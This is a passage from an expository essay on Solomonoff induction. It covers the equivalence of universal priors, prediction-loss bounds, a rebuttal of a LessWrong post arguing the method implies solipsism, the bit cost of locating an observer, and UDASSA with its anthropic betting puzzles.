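For a long time, mathematicians knew only that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. For any M and any universal mixture ξ, there are constants a and b such that M(x) ≤ a·ξ(x) and ξ(x) ≤ b·M(x) for every x. The two could still give different predictions, because a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the numerator and denominator could be off in opposite directions. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that every M defined by a universal machine exactly equals some mixture over all the semimeasures in Levin's class, and every such mixture exactly equals the M of some universal machine. The only exception is the empty string, to which M gives probability 1 under their definition and a mixture always gives less.

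To get from programs to a mixture, they split each program into a header, which tells the universal machine which machine to imitate, and the input for that machine. The weight of the whole program is the weight of the header times the weight of the input, since 2^−(a+b) = 2^−a × 2^−b. Grouping the programs by header gives

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(h_i) ν_i(x),

where h_i is the header for machine i, and ν_i(x) is the probability that machine i prints x when coin flips supply its input. Each header's weight is positive, and by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most one. Levin had shown that the ν_i include every member of his class, apart from the same technicality about the empty string. The sum is therefore a mixture of the required kind. For the fair coin, the 8 bits are the header and 1010 is the input.

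The list of machines includes the universal machine itself. Its header makes the universal machine simulate itself and run whatever program comes next, so the corresponding ν_i is M. In the full theory, then, one hypothesis gives exactly the mixture's probabilities, although none of the four in the example did. That hypothesis describes no particular world because it only runs other programs.

The other direction starts from a mixture and builds a machine for it. A prior weight in the mixture may be a number such as 3/8, which no single header can have. But 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8, so the machine can use two headers for the same hypothesis, one of two bits and one of three. Wood and colleagues split each weight into powers of one half, possibly infinitely many, as a computer approximates the weight from below. By a standard theorem on codes, headers of the right lengths can then be chosen so that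 none is the beginning of another. After reading a header, the new machine imitates the machine assigned to that header. Coin flips on its tape therefore select each hypothesis with probability exactly equal to its weight in the mixture.

Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, found a gap in this half of the proof. The construction uses a list of machines that together produce every semimeasure in the class, but the list might omit some machines, in which case the new machine might not be universal. Different machines can produce the same semimeasure, and some machines that produce M are not universal. He repaired the proof by replacing one machine in the list with a universal machine that produces the same semimeasure. This changes no probabilities and makes the new machine universal.

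Sterkenburg also showed that the coin used to fill the input tape need not be fair. If it lands on 1 two thirds of the time, the program 11 has probability 4/9 and the program 00 has probability 1/9, so programs of the same length can have different weights. Varying the universal machine still gives the same set of functions M as with a fair coin. The result holds for any computable source of input that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, provided that every header has some chance of appearing.

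Rathmanner and Hutter start by treating all programs of equal length alike, arrive at a predictor that favours short descriptions, and call this a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg replies that the equal treatment comes from one way of defining M, because a biased coin with a suitably different machine gives the same M. His objection to the derivation seems right, but it doesn't show that the weights could be equal. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights add up to at most one, so all but finitely many must weigh less than a thousandth, or any other positive amount. The theorem doesn't determine which hypotheses get the larger weights.

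The mixture form also changes what counts as one hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter say that people tend to imagine a meaningful mechanism behind the observations, but that a complete hypothesis need only specify a probability distribution over them. By that standard, the alternating program and the blinker world are one hypothesis because they are observationally equivalent. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines the prior weight of a distribution as the total weight of all the headers that produce it. A distribution can therefore have a large prior weight because it has one short description or because it has many longer ones, as might happen when the same physics can be written in many coordinate systems. To distinguish the blinker world's grid from the alternating program's flipped bit, we have to weigh programs, since the distribution they share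 doesn't specify a grid.

### How much the predictor can lose

Mathematicians judge the predictor by comparing it with one that used the right hypothesis from the start. One way to score both is log loss, where the penalty for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to the symbol that arrived. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for one half, and ten bits for 1/1,024. It is infinite for a probability of zero, so following only the leading hypothesis is risky. For example, a predictor that used only the alternating program would have an infinite total loss after a single 0 in the wrong place, however well it predicted afterward.

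On the data 1010, the mixture of four hypotheses assigned probabilities of about 0.60, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.84 to the successive bits. Its penalties were 0.73, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.26 bits, for a total of 1.99. The coin's penalty was one bit each time, or 4 in total, and the alternating program's was zero.

Sterkenburg shows that, for any mixture and any data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w_i, where w_i is the hypothesis's prior weight. For a hypothesis of ℓ bits with prior weight 2^−ℓ, the excess is at most ℓ bits, however long the data run.

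1. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, and logarithms turn products into sums. The total log loss of hypothesis i on the data x is therefore −log₂ ν_i(x). For a mixture whose prior weights add up to one, it is −log₂ ξ(x), and if they add up to less, the loss is smaller still.
2. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w_i ν_i(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x).
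3. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality and gives −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ w_i − log₂ ν_i(x). Subtracting the loss of hypothesis i leaves −log₂ w_i.

In the example, the alternating program has a prior weight of 64/321 after we rescale the four weights to add up to one. The mixture can therefore lose at most 2.33 bits more than the alternating program. It has lost 1.99 bits after the first four bits of the sequence, so it can lose only about a third of a bit more, however long the alternation continues.

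This bound doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose the data come from a coin whose bias is a number that no computer can calculate. No computable hypothesis has exactly the right probabilities, but Laplace's rule predicts another 1 after n flips with k ones with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches the bias as n grows. The rule is computable, so M contains it, and M's total log loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns against reading more into the bound than this, because a mixture doesn't always come to predict a sequence correctly when one of its hypotheses does.

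To say how close M comes to the true probabilities, we have to assume that there are some. Let μ be a computable probability distribution from which the data come, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. Then

Σ E[(M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

where x is the sequence received before each prediction, the sum runs over all predictions from the first onwards, and E stands for the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The bound follows from the one on log loss. M gives μ a weight of at least 2^−K(μ), so on average its total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in the units of natural logarithms. At every step, in those units, the average extra loss is at least twice the squared error, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Dividing by two gives the bound. Hutter states it without the division, as K(μ) ln 2, because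 he adds up the squared errors for both symbols. Under other conventions for measuring K(μ), a constant is added to the bound.

If K(μ) is 100, the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so M can be expected to miss the true probability by 0.1 or more at most about 3,466 times, however many predictions it makes. For errors of 0.5 or more, the limit is about 139.

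Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers someone who acts on each of M's forecasts and then loses between 0 and 1, depending on the action and the symbol that arrives. He shows that the square roots of this person's expected total loss and that of someone who knows μ differ by at most √(2 K(μ) ln 2), up to a constant in K(μ). For K(μ) = 100, that is about 11.8. If the person who knows μ has an expected total loss of 10,000, the person who relies on M has one of at most about 12,500. If the person who knows μ expects to lose a million, the person who relies on M expects to lose at most about 1,024,000, so the maximum extra loss falls from about 25 per cent to about 2 per cent.

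We can't tell from these totals when the errors will come. After a run of n ones, M gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for the number n. This probability doesn't fall smoothly, because some large numbers have short descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that M gives a 0 a higher probability after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both are tiny. They think these peaks are partly reasonable, since changes in nature and technology sometimes fall on simple numbers. They add that people seldom know exactly how many observations they have made, and averaging over that uncertainty would smooth out the peaks.

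Hutter also bounds the errors that remain after some data have come in. This bound replaces K(μ) with the length of the shortest program for μ that can use the data so far as input, plus a term for the number of observations. His example is a sequence that repeats one picture forever, where the shortest program for the picture has a million bits. The original bound is on the order of a million, almost all of it to allow for errors made while learning the picture. After the picture has appeared once, a program only has to copy it, so the new bound is a small constant.

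The log-loss bound and the squared-error bound compare only the probabilities that M and a hypothesis give to observation sequences, so M can satisfy both without putting most of its weight on the right world. Suppose the bits come from the sensor in the blinker world. The distribution μ then gives probability 1 to 1010…. The shortest of the example programs for this sequence is the 10-bit alternating program, which contains no grid, even though the grid in the 30-bit blinker world produced the data. Because of the shorter program, the bound on the total squared error is about 3.5. It would be about 10.4 if the blinker world were the only program for the sequence.

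## Does every hypothesis describe a one-dimensional world?

In the blinker example, the predictor soon forecasts well with almost all its weight on a program that contains no grid. Some readers go further and conclude that no hypothesis in Solomonoff's method can contain a world beyond the data. Mergimio H. Doefevmil draws this conclusion in *Solomonoff’s solipsism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own mind, and the post claims that Solomonoff induction gives zero probability to solipsism being false.

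The stated reason is that all the probability goes to world models that are one-dimensional sequences of states, where every state has exactly one successor, except the last state if the sequence ends. Doefevmil asks whether this means we should modify the method or perhaps there is no "we" after all. Several readers replied that the reason is mistaken, and Doefevmil then added a note limiting the claim to deterministic computing.

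### The argument at its strongest

The post is only a few sentences long, but the theory contains results that seem to support it. M depends only on how long programs are and what they print, and everything they print is a line of symbols. Even a hypothesis that involves chance is an average of deterministic ones, so it seems that M contains nothing but single sequences. The full argument would then run as follows:

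1. A hypothesis is a program, and a program prints a one-dimensional sequence.
2. What the program prints is the world that the hypothesis describes.
3. A world that consists of one observer's sequence contains nothing besides that observer.
4. All the weight goes to hypotheses of this kind, so none is left for a world with anything else in it.

Programs do print one-dimensional sequences, but the argument mistakenly equates the printed sequence with the world, and every later step depends on that mistake.

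### Lines of states and what the states contain

The phrase "sequence of states where every state has precisely one successor" fits the machine's configurations, not the data. A configuration is the complete condition of the machine, meaning the contents of its tapes, the positions of its heads and its place in its instructions. Each configuration has exactly one successor. In the string 110010, a 1 follows the first 1 and a 0 follows the second, so the symbol 1 has no single successor.

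A deterministic machine's configurations form a line through time, but each configuration can contain a great deal. When the machine runs the blinker world, its work tape holds all 25 cells. Each state of the grid has exactly one successor, but the grid is still two-dimensional. Similarly, in Newton's mechanics, the positions and velocities of the planets at one moment determine those at every later moment, but the solar system still has more than one planet, and the planets don't have to lie on a line.

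A hypothesis can also contain other observers. Suppose a world program q computes a room with two robots, A and B, each with a camera, and an observer program s outputs the pictures from A's camera. q computes B's behavior by the same rules as A's, and it can't leave B out, because B may walk in front of A's camera. If we change the number in s that selects the robot, s outputs B's observation sequence instead. Nothing in q marks A as the only observer. This doesn't settle whether a robot has a mind, but if A has one, then B does too.

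One reply to *Solomonoff's solipsism* describes a hypothesis that could include the general laws of a universe, 13.7 billion years of its history and one observer with a particular sensory apparatus. At some moment, the hypothesis might give the next bit a probability of 0.9 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. Those two probabilities are its forecast, while the 13.7 billion years of history are part of its world model. Another reply describes a hypothesis with simple laws that govern an eternal universe and a camera that is about to break. This hypothesis predicts that the data will soon stop, although its world goes on forever.

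### Small weights and zero weights

The blinker world in the earlier example has 30 bits, so its prior weight is 2^−30, or about one in a billion. Alternating data can't reduce this weight to zero. After we rescale the weights of the four hypotheses to add up to one, the blinker world starts with 0.19 millionths of the total. It has 0.75 millionths after the data 1010, and it would approach 0.95 millionths if the alternation continued forever. Its share would grow about fivefold because the blinker world keeps its weight while the coin and the switching program lose theirs.

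The 10-bit alternating program keeps about a million times the weight of the blinker world, because both give the same probability to all data. That ratio comes from program lengths made up for the example. With richer data, the shortest program may be one that computes a world. The last reply to the post grants that some simpler program might predict the data without containing any other reality, but suggests that in a universe with computable rules, a general model of the universe plus a "you are here" would stay close to the best. Whether it would depends partly on how many bits the "you are here" takes.

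Some hypotheses do have a weight of zero. A 0 after 1010 would eliminate the blinker world, but it would also eliminate the alternating program, so the grid would make no difference.

Other hypotheses have no weight because no program can express them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a repost of the dialogue with the barrel of balls, a reader called CronoDAS gives the example of a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so no computable hypothesis describes a world with a working oracle. M still gives a positive probability to any finite list of the oracle's answers, since some program prints that list.

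Sterkenburg treats the restriction to computable data sources as an assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature doesn't share statisticians' computability restrictions. So the method excludes uncomputable worlds by definition, regardless of how many dimensions or observers they have. Someone who thinks that minds are uncomputable could argue that the method leaves out other people, but that argument differs from the one in the post and would also leave out the observer's own mind.

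If only a program's output counts, "the probability that solipsism is not true" is also undefined, because M gives probabilities to strings of bits, and the same strings could arrive whether or not other people exist. If the inside of the program counts too, someone would have to decide which programs contain other people and add up their weights. A single such program makes the total greater than zero.

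### Deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic machines

Doefevmil replied to the objections by suggesting that the result depends on the kind of Turing machine. A deterministic one would lead to one-dimensional sequences and guaranteed solipsism, while a nondeterministic one would allow "multi-dimensional sequences". The note at the top of the post adds that Solomonoff induction doesn't prescribe either kind.

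In everyday speech "nondeterministic" often means "random", but computer scientists use the word for something else.

| Machine | Next step | Result for a given input |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The rules allow only one | One output |
| Nondeterministic | The rules may allow several, without probabilities | A set of possible outputs |
| Probabilistic | The rules may allow several, and coin flips decide | A probability for each output |

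A nondeterministic machine that may print either a 0 or a 1 at each of three steps has eight possible outputs, from 000 to 111, but its definition assigns them no probabilities. It can't serve as a hypothesis without them, because Bayes' rule needs the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data. If a fair coin determines each digit, every output has probability 1/8, and the machine is the fair-coin hypothesis from the earlier example.

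A deterministic machine can do everything a nondeterministic one can by following all the branches. After one step it has the list 0, 1. After two steps it has 00, 01, 10, 11, and after three it has all eight three-bit strings. Each list has exactly one successor, even though the number of branches doubles at each step. Following every branch may take far longer than following one, but running time doesn't affect a program's weight. One of the replies notes that the two kinds of machine can compute the same functions. The difference between them matters when studying how long a problem takes to solve.

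A deterministic machine with no random input can only print fixed sequences, so adding randomness extends what it can do. In Solomonoff's method, the coin flips on the input tape already supply that randomness, so the method includes probabilistic hypotheses.

Amending the argument to use nondeterministic machines wouldn't rescue it, even if they could express more hypotheses. Along any one branch, such a machine still writes its output as a line. If the output is the world, a nondeterministic machine gives us several one-dimensional worlds. If the world can instead be something the machine computes on the way to its output, a deterministic machine is already sufficient.

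### The larger world as an "extra add-on"

Doefevmil also had a better answer to the critics. Doefevmil understood them to be saying that a larger reality can contain the predicted sequence, and replied that this reality is "an extra add-on" that appears nowhere in the original Solomonoff induction.

Part of this is right. The definition of M doesn't include a world, and the predictor receives its data as one stream, ordered in time. Hutter goes almost as far as the post. In the theory of knowledge he calls "spartan", the only observation is a string of bits, and all higher concepts are pure "imagination" that people construct from it. Yet he also assumes an objective world that doesn't depend on any observer. These views are consistent because the first is about an observer's evidence and the second is about what exists.

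Leaving something out of a description does not imply that it doesn't exist. A weather station's temperature record doesn't include wind, but that doesn't mean the air was still. Solipsism follows from the definition of M only if we add the premise that nothing exists except what the definition mentions. That premise would also rule out the solipsist's own mind, because the definition mentions strings, programs and a machine, but no observer or mind.

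The term "add-on" is also misleading for some hypotheses. In the blinker program, the grid produces the bits, so the program would have nothing to print without it. A different program could flip a single bit to print 1010… and also compute a grid that never affects the output. That grid is an add-on, and it makes the program longer. Both programs have positive weight.

The alternating program has no grid, but none of its instructions means that grids don't exist or that there is nothing else. If we read it as a solipsist hypothesis, we add that claim ourselves, just as we would add a lamp if we read the program as describing one.

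According to the last reply, a hypothesis can be any computable model that predicts the sequence, including one that would also predict a larger reality "if queried in that way". The blinker program starts reading at position 12, and a query might consist of changing that number to 13. The program then prints the history of the middle cell, which the sensor never observed. The alternating program has no such number to change. The two programs differ in what we could learn from them about unobserved things, but this difference doesn't affect M.

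A reader commenting on *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* objects to the idea of a world model because programs are lists of commands, such as "add one to register A", and commands don't describe anything. If this is correct, no hypothesis implies either that other people exist or that the observer is alone, so the objection weakens the argument for solipsism as much as the case against it.

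The same reader claims that a Solomonoff predictor inside a simulated world must be wrong about reality, because it will find the program that generates the simulation without noticing that it is a simulation. "Incomplete" seems fairer than "wrong". The program leaves out the computer that runs it, but this omission doesn't imply that there is no computer, and longer programs that include the computer also have some weight. The objection would be stronger if giving a program the most weight meant believing that nothing exists outside the world it generates, but whether it means that is a separate question.

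The definition of M leaves people free to decide whether to put the observer first. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) does so, proposing that the foundations of physics should start by asking what you should believe you will experience next, instead of "what is the case in the world?" This is similar to the post's view, but Müller treats the approach as needing arguments, and his first concerns how to understand quantum theory.

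### Where the confusion comes from

Expositions of the theory often use one string for both the data and the universe. Even Hutter, who otherwise separates them by using two programs, does this when he justifies Occam's razor. To simplify the argument, he sets the observer program s to the identity, so s outputs everything it reads unchanged. The observer then sees the whole universe, and the observation sequence o equals the universe string u.

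With this assumption, he counts programs much as in the earlier count of 30-bit strings. If the shortest program for the observations so far has l bits, and the shortest program for those observations followed by a particular continuation has m bits, that continuation has a probability of about 2^−(m−l).

Hutter concludes that we are most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest one consistent with our past observations. The counting involves only strings, but he can draw a conclusion about universes because he has assumed that the observed string is a full record of a universe. A reader who starts with this passage could easily conclude that a hypothesis always describes a universe made of the hypothesis's output.

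Even with this assumption, the universe needn't be one-dimensional. An observer who saw the whole blinker world would receive a string that still encodes a two-dimensional grid. The assumption removes only the unobserved part of the world. Hutter also writes in his introduction that a deterministic model is "just" (his quotation marks) a compact representation of an observation string.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Optimization Process, makes the same substitution, recasting the task as working out which program is running your environment. This reframing is harmless as long as "environment" includes everything the program computes, and not just the output tape, which contains only a line of bits.

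The word "hypothesis" adds to the confusion. It can mean a possible source of the data, and then it is natural to ask what kind of world that source is. But Sterkenburg also describes the mixture as a predictor that pools the forecasts of many other predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well. In that description, a hypothesis is like a weather forecaster. Two forecasters may both announce a 70 per cent chance of rain, one using a model of the atmosphere and the other a rule of thumb. They are scored only on their percentages, and nobody expects the modelled atmosphere to be shaped like a list of percentages. The commenter on *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* similarly complains that the words "true", "model" and "hypothesis" leave it unclear whether the speaker means accurate prediction or correspondence to reality.

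### Questions for any argument of this kind

The same mistake can appear in arguments unrelated to solipsism. For example, someone might argue that the universe must be a computer because every hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a computer program.

- What does "sequence" refer to? It could be the data, the forecast continuations, the configurations of the machine or the history of a world.
- Does the argument take a feature of the machine or the notation and attribute it to the world? A program that computes a storm runs on a tape, but the storm it describes doesn't.
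- Would the conclusion change if we replaced a program with another of the same length and output? If it would, the conclusion depends on how the program works, and M alone can't support it.
- When the argument gives something a probability of zero, has the data refuted it, is it uncomputable, or does it just have a long description? It may also be a statement to which M gives no probability.
- Does the argument move from "the definition doesn't mention this" to "this doesn't exist"? If so, try the same step on the person making the argument, whom the definition doesn't mention either.

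## How many bits it costs to say where the observer is

A hypothesis that contains a world must also specify where the observer is, and how well it does against other hypotheses depends on how many bits that takes. Someone who knows the state of every cell of the blinker world at every generation still can't predict the sensor's first bit without knowing where the sensor is, because the bit is 1 if the sensor is on one of the three live cells and 0 if it is on any of the other 22.

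The localisation cost is the number of bits an observer program needs to specify where in the world it reads the data. Suppose the observer program for the blinker world picks its cell with a five-bit pointer, which is enough for up to 32 cells. Each pointer then multiplies the weight of the world program by 1/32. Twenty of the 25 cells give 0000…, so their pointers have a combined factor of 20/32, the same as a single pointer of about 0.7 bits. Two cells give 1010…, and their combined factor of 2/32 is equivalent to four bits. Only the middle cell gives 1111…, which takes the full five bits. Since M adds up the weights from all the pointers that fit the data, the localisation cost covers only as much of the location as the data reveal.

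### Hutter's selection rule

Hutter builds this price into a rule for choosing between theories. Among the pairs (q, s) that reproduce all the observations so far, physicists should select the one with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s),

where Length is the number of bits in a program. The rule keeps only one pair, so it charges five bits for a sensor in the corner of the grid, even though 19 other cells would have given the same zeros.

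If the programs compute probabilities, a third term joins the sum:

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|.

The new term is the log loss on the observations o, which is the number of bits needed to record what happened, given the theory's forecasts. Similarly, a deterministic theory that gets part of the data wrong needs extra bits for a table of corrections. Raising 2 to the negative of the whole sum gives the pair's prior weight times the probability the pair assigned to the data, so Hutter's rule selects the pair with the greatest posterior weight.

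### From all the stars to one person

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to locate one person in our universe. He assumes there are about 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ stars today, and multiplies by three to include those that have burned out, since an average star lasts perhaps five billion years and the universe is 14 billion years old. An observer program could sort all these stars by the date they formed and give the Sun's number in the list, which takes log₂(3 × 10²²), or about 75 bits. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. Population growth since 2010 hasn't changed the total, because 33 bits are enough for 8.6 billion people.

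The 111-bit address is short compared with the laws of physics. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. That is 16,000 bits, so the address would add less than one per cent. The address is also short compared with the data. A theory that is 111 bits longer than its rival makes up the difference by predicting with certainty 111 bits that the rival leaves at even odds. One frame from the webcam described earlier contains about 66 million bits.

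But the 111 bits cover only the index numbers. To use them, the observer program also has to recognise and sort the stars, planets and people in the string u. It could use coordinates instead, which Hutter says would take more bits, though still very few. A position to the nearest metre across the observable universe takes about 90 bits for each dimension of space, and a time to the nearest second since the big bang takes 59, which comes to about 330 bits. The program would still have to turn the matter at that position into an observation sequence. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers a program that simulates the whole universe to predict what one human types, and expects that picking out the typing would be very complicated. So specifying the observer's location seems to take few bits, but extracting the observations from the data there may take far more.

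### Putting the Sun at the centre

Hutter describes a young child who believes it is the centre of the world and always at coordinates (0, 0, 0), so its location takes no bits to specify. When the child learns that it is one of billions of people on the Earth, it needs the 33 bits to specify which one it is. Moving the Sun to the centre adds the three bits for the Earth, and modern cosmology adds the 75 for the Sun. Each larger model also raises a new question, such as why we are on this planet and not another. People accepted the larger models because they predicted more or needed fewer parameters, and these gains far outweighed the extra bits needed to locate the observer.

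For the two models of the planets, the main cost to the observer program is converting positions around the Sun into directions seen from the Earth. Hutter first supposes that both models fit the astronomical tables perfectly. Writing G for the model with the Earth at the centre and H for the one with the Sun there, H wins if and only if

Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G).

The left side is the number of bits H saves in the world program, and the right side is the number it adds to the observer program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G needs 5,000 bits for the world and 200 for the observer, while H needs 3,000 and 900. H saves 2,000 bits and adds 700, so its total is 1,300 bits shorter. If the change of coordinates had added 2,300 bits, G's total would have been 300 bits shorter, even though its world program is longer.

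The models don't fit the tables equally well, so the comparison also has to include corrections. If H gets one more binary digit right in each of 10,000 recorded positions, G needs 10,000 more bits of corrections, far more than anything else in the example. Hutter thinks that greater accuracy makes the Sun-centred model clearly superior. He adds that its first version predicted no better than its rival and was preferable only because it was simpler. By his rule, simplicity alone could have justified the change if it saved more bits in q than the new coordinates required.

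### A string with everything in it

A very short world program can print the string of all the counting numbers in binary, so nearly all of this theory's bits are in s. The history of our universe, u, is a binary number, so it appears in the string when the count reaches it. But writing its position takes at least as many bits as writing u itself. Hutter calls such a theory a theory of nothing, since anyone who could give the position would already know u.

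For example, the sequence 110010 is 50 in binary, and the fiftieth number in the string begins at position 238. Writing 238 takes eight bits, so the pointer is longer than the six-bit sequence itself. The same sequence also appears much earlier, at position 5, where the end of 11 runs into 100 and then 101. But such shortcuts are rare. Fewer than 2^(n−10) positions can be written with n − 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit sequences can start at any of them.

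Without a pointer, the forecast is the same as for a fair coin if all the places in the string that fit the data are weighted equally. Patterns of the same length occur equally often in the string, so 110010 is followed by 0 half the time and by 1 half the time.

The multiverse of all computable universes is a milder case, because its q and s together are longer than those of ordinary physics by only a constant. The string of all numbers has the shortest q, followed by the multiverse and then physics. The order reverses when the length of s is included, so physics has the shortest total.

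### When a world and a pointer are the shortest account

If a pair (q, s) produces the data, the shortest program for the data can't be longer than Length(q) + Length(s) plus the small overhead of joining the two. M's total log loss on the data can't exceed that limit either. The limit holds however much data comes in and whether or not the world described by q exists.

Other programs may be shorter than the pair. The 10-bit alternating program, for example, is shorter than the 30-bit blinker world. A program that lists the data is also shorter when the data are short. With Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for physics and 111 for the address, no pair of this kind could be shorter than a list until the data exceeded 16,111 bits. That is about a four-thousandth of one webcam frame, although the bits needed to read the data would raise the threshold.

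A program that simulates a world tends to be shorter than one that stores the observations when the same few rules account for a large amount of varied data. Suppose a sensor sees the whole of a Game of Life grid with 1,000 cells, and the pattern on it goes through 100 different states before it repeats. A program that stores all the states and prints them in a loop needs about 100,000 bits, while one that stores the first state and applies Conway's rules needs 1,000 bits plus the rules. If the pattern has only two states, storing both takes 1,000 bits more than storing the first, so the simulation is shorter only if the rules take fewer than 1,000 bits. For the blinker on its five-by-five grid, the rules would have to take fewer than 25 bits.

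Xu suggests that a program could predict what a person types by simulating the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. A smaller simulation makes s shorter, because the person is easier to find in it. But it makes q longer, because the present state of the Earth probably takes many more bits to describe than the initial conditions of the universe. Xu thinks that simulating the whole universe may take the shortest program, since running time doesn't add to a program's length. Other programs might use the same code for the world and the pointer, which would make them shorter than any pair with separate parts. So it remains a conjecture that pairs have most of the weight for data like ours.

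### Using the price to decide who you are

Some people also use this number of bits to work out which observer in the world you should expect to be. Their proposal is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Dai later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might be in, instead of first working out which one it is in.

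The programmer Hal Finney describes the proposal in *Summary of UDASSA*. He divides experience into observer-moments, each so short that the observer notices no change within it. The measure of an observer-moment is the probability that a universal machine running a random program prints the string that encodes it. He adds a principle that he admits is vague: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object."

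Finney strongly suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs in two parts, one that creates a universe (q in this report) and one that selects the observer (s). A second exact copy of an observer gives s another place to select, so copies add measure. If two observers live in the same world, q is the same for both, so any difference in measure comes from s, and the observer who is easier to specify has more.

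A long row of blinkers, numbered from 1, can show how large the difference might be. Each blinker has a sensor on the left end of its bar, and every sensor receives 1010…. Suppose s picks a sensor by its number, written in the self-delimiting code from the first section, where a prefix gives the length.

| Sensor | Bits for its number | Weight compared with the first sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
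| 2 | 7 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 14 | 1/1,024 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | about 1 in 134 million |

A better code would give extra weight to round numbers such as a million. The weights don't affect the prediction of the next bit, because all the sensors receive the same data. They matter when an observer asks which sensor it has or is about to look at its number.

An advantage of the unequal weights is that the proposal can assign probabilities even in an infinite universe, where a rule of counting every observer equally breaks down. If the row of sensors has no end, equal positive weights would add up to infinity, but the weights of the self-delimiting numbers add up to at most one, by Kraft's inequality.

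### Objections to the unequal weights

The sensors in the row are physically alike, so it seems strange that someone's number should affect how likely you are to be that person. For example, if one person is behind sensor 1 and another is behind sensor 2, and they have the same experiences and don't know their numbers, the table implies that each should give odds of 8 to 1 on being number 1. If both are offered a bet that pays number 1 one coin and costs number 2 four coins, each expects to gain 8/9 − 4/9 = 4/9 of a coin. Both therefore accept, and together they lose three coins every time.

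Defenders can reply that the table comes from an invented code, and that the real shortest pointers may have nothing to do with numbers in a row. We don't know which of the two people is easier to specify, so we might as well give them equal odds. That avoids the bad bet, but the equal odds then depend on our ignorance of the weights and would no longer be justified once we learned them. Others take the weights to measure how much they care about each observer, rather than who they are likely to be. This removes the claim about probability, but they still care eight times as much about one person as about another because of a number.

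The Alignment Forum's entry *UDASSA* gives another defence, which is that the proposal's disadvantage against any other sampling rule has a limit that depends only on how complicated the other rule is. For example, one possible observer program uses coin flips to pick one of a million sensors, with equal chances. If that instruction takes eight bits, every sensor has at least 1/256 of an equal share, whatever the other pointers do. So no observer's weight can fall far below an equal share if equal sampling is easy to describe. But the limit doesn't stop the first sensor from having far more than an equal share. In the code above, it has 1/16 of the total available to all pointers, when an equal share would be one in a million.

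I find the dependence on the universal machine more damaging than the bet. A translator between two machines may take hundreds of bits, while the pointers in the table differ by at most 27 bits, so changing the machine could reverse the order of the observers. When M predicts a long observation sequence, more data can make up for an awkward choice of machine, but the data from the row of blinkers can't, because they are identical for every sensor and so give no evidence about which one they come from.

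Finney's principle also raises the question of why you should expect to be an observer at all. He notices that it seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and the number 3 surely has a shorter description than any person. He answers that we should compare ourselves only with information objects of similar nature and complexity. This restriction is reasonable, but it adds an assumption. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't need it, because it starts from the data it has received and ignores every program whose output doesn't match that data.

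Finney also assumes that only information objects exist, including numbers, universes and observers. Someone who believes in ordinary physical objects can reject this assumption and still count the bits that point to the observer as part of a hypothesis's length.

### Copying someone and taking bets

The length of a pointer also affects whether you should expect to live in a world with many copies of you. Philosophers discuss a "presumptuous philosopher" who holds that a universe with a trillion times as many copies of you is a trillion times as likely. If it takes log₂ N bits to pick out each of N copies, each has a weight of 1/N and together they weigh as much as one uncopied person, so the extra copies don't make the larger universe more likely.

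*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* argues against this result with a betting game. A powerful being flips a coin and copies you if it lands one way. Specifying one of two copies takes an extra bit, so you give probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each copy. Later, if there are two of you, the being shoots one. The post claims that specifying the survivor no longer takes the extra bit, so the probabilities become 1/2 for being uncopied and 1/2 for being the survivor. The game exploits this change with three bets, staked in chocolate bars.

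1. Before the shooting, the uncopied person gains 2 bars and each copy loses 1.9.
2. Still before it, the copy who will survive loses 0.5 and the copy who will die gains 1.
3. After it, the uncopied person loses 2 and the survivor gains 2.1.

Each bet looks favourable when the being offers it. Someone who accepts all three ends with nothing if uncopied, loses 0.3 bars as the survivor and loses 0.9 as the copy who dies.

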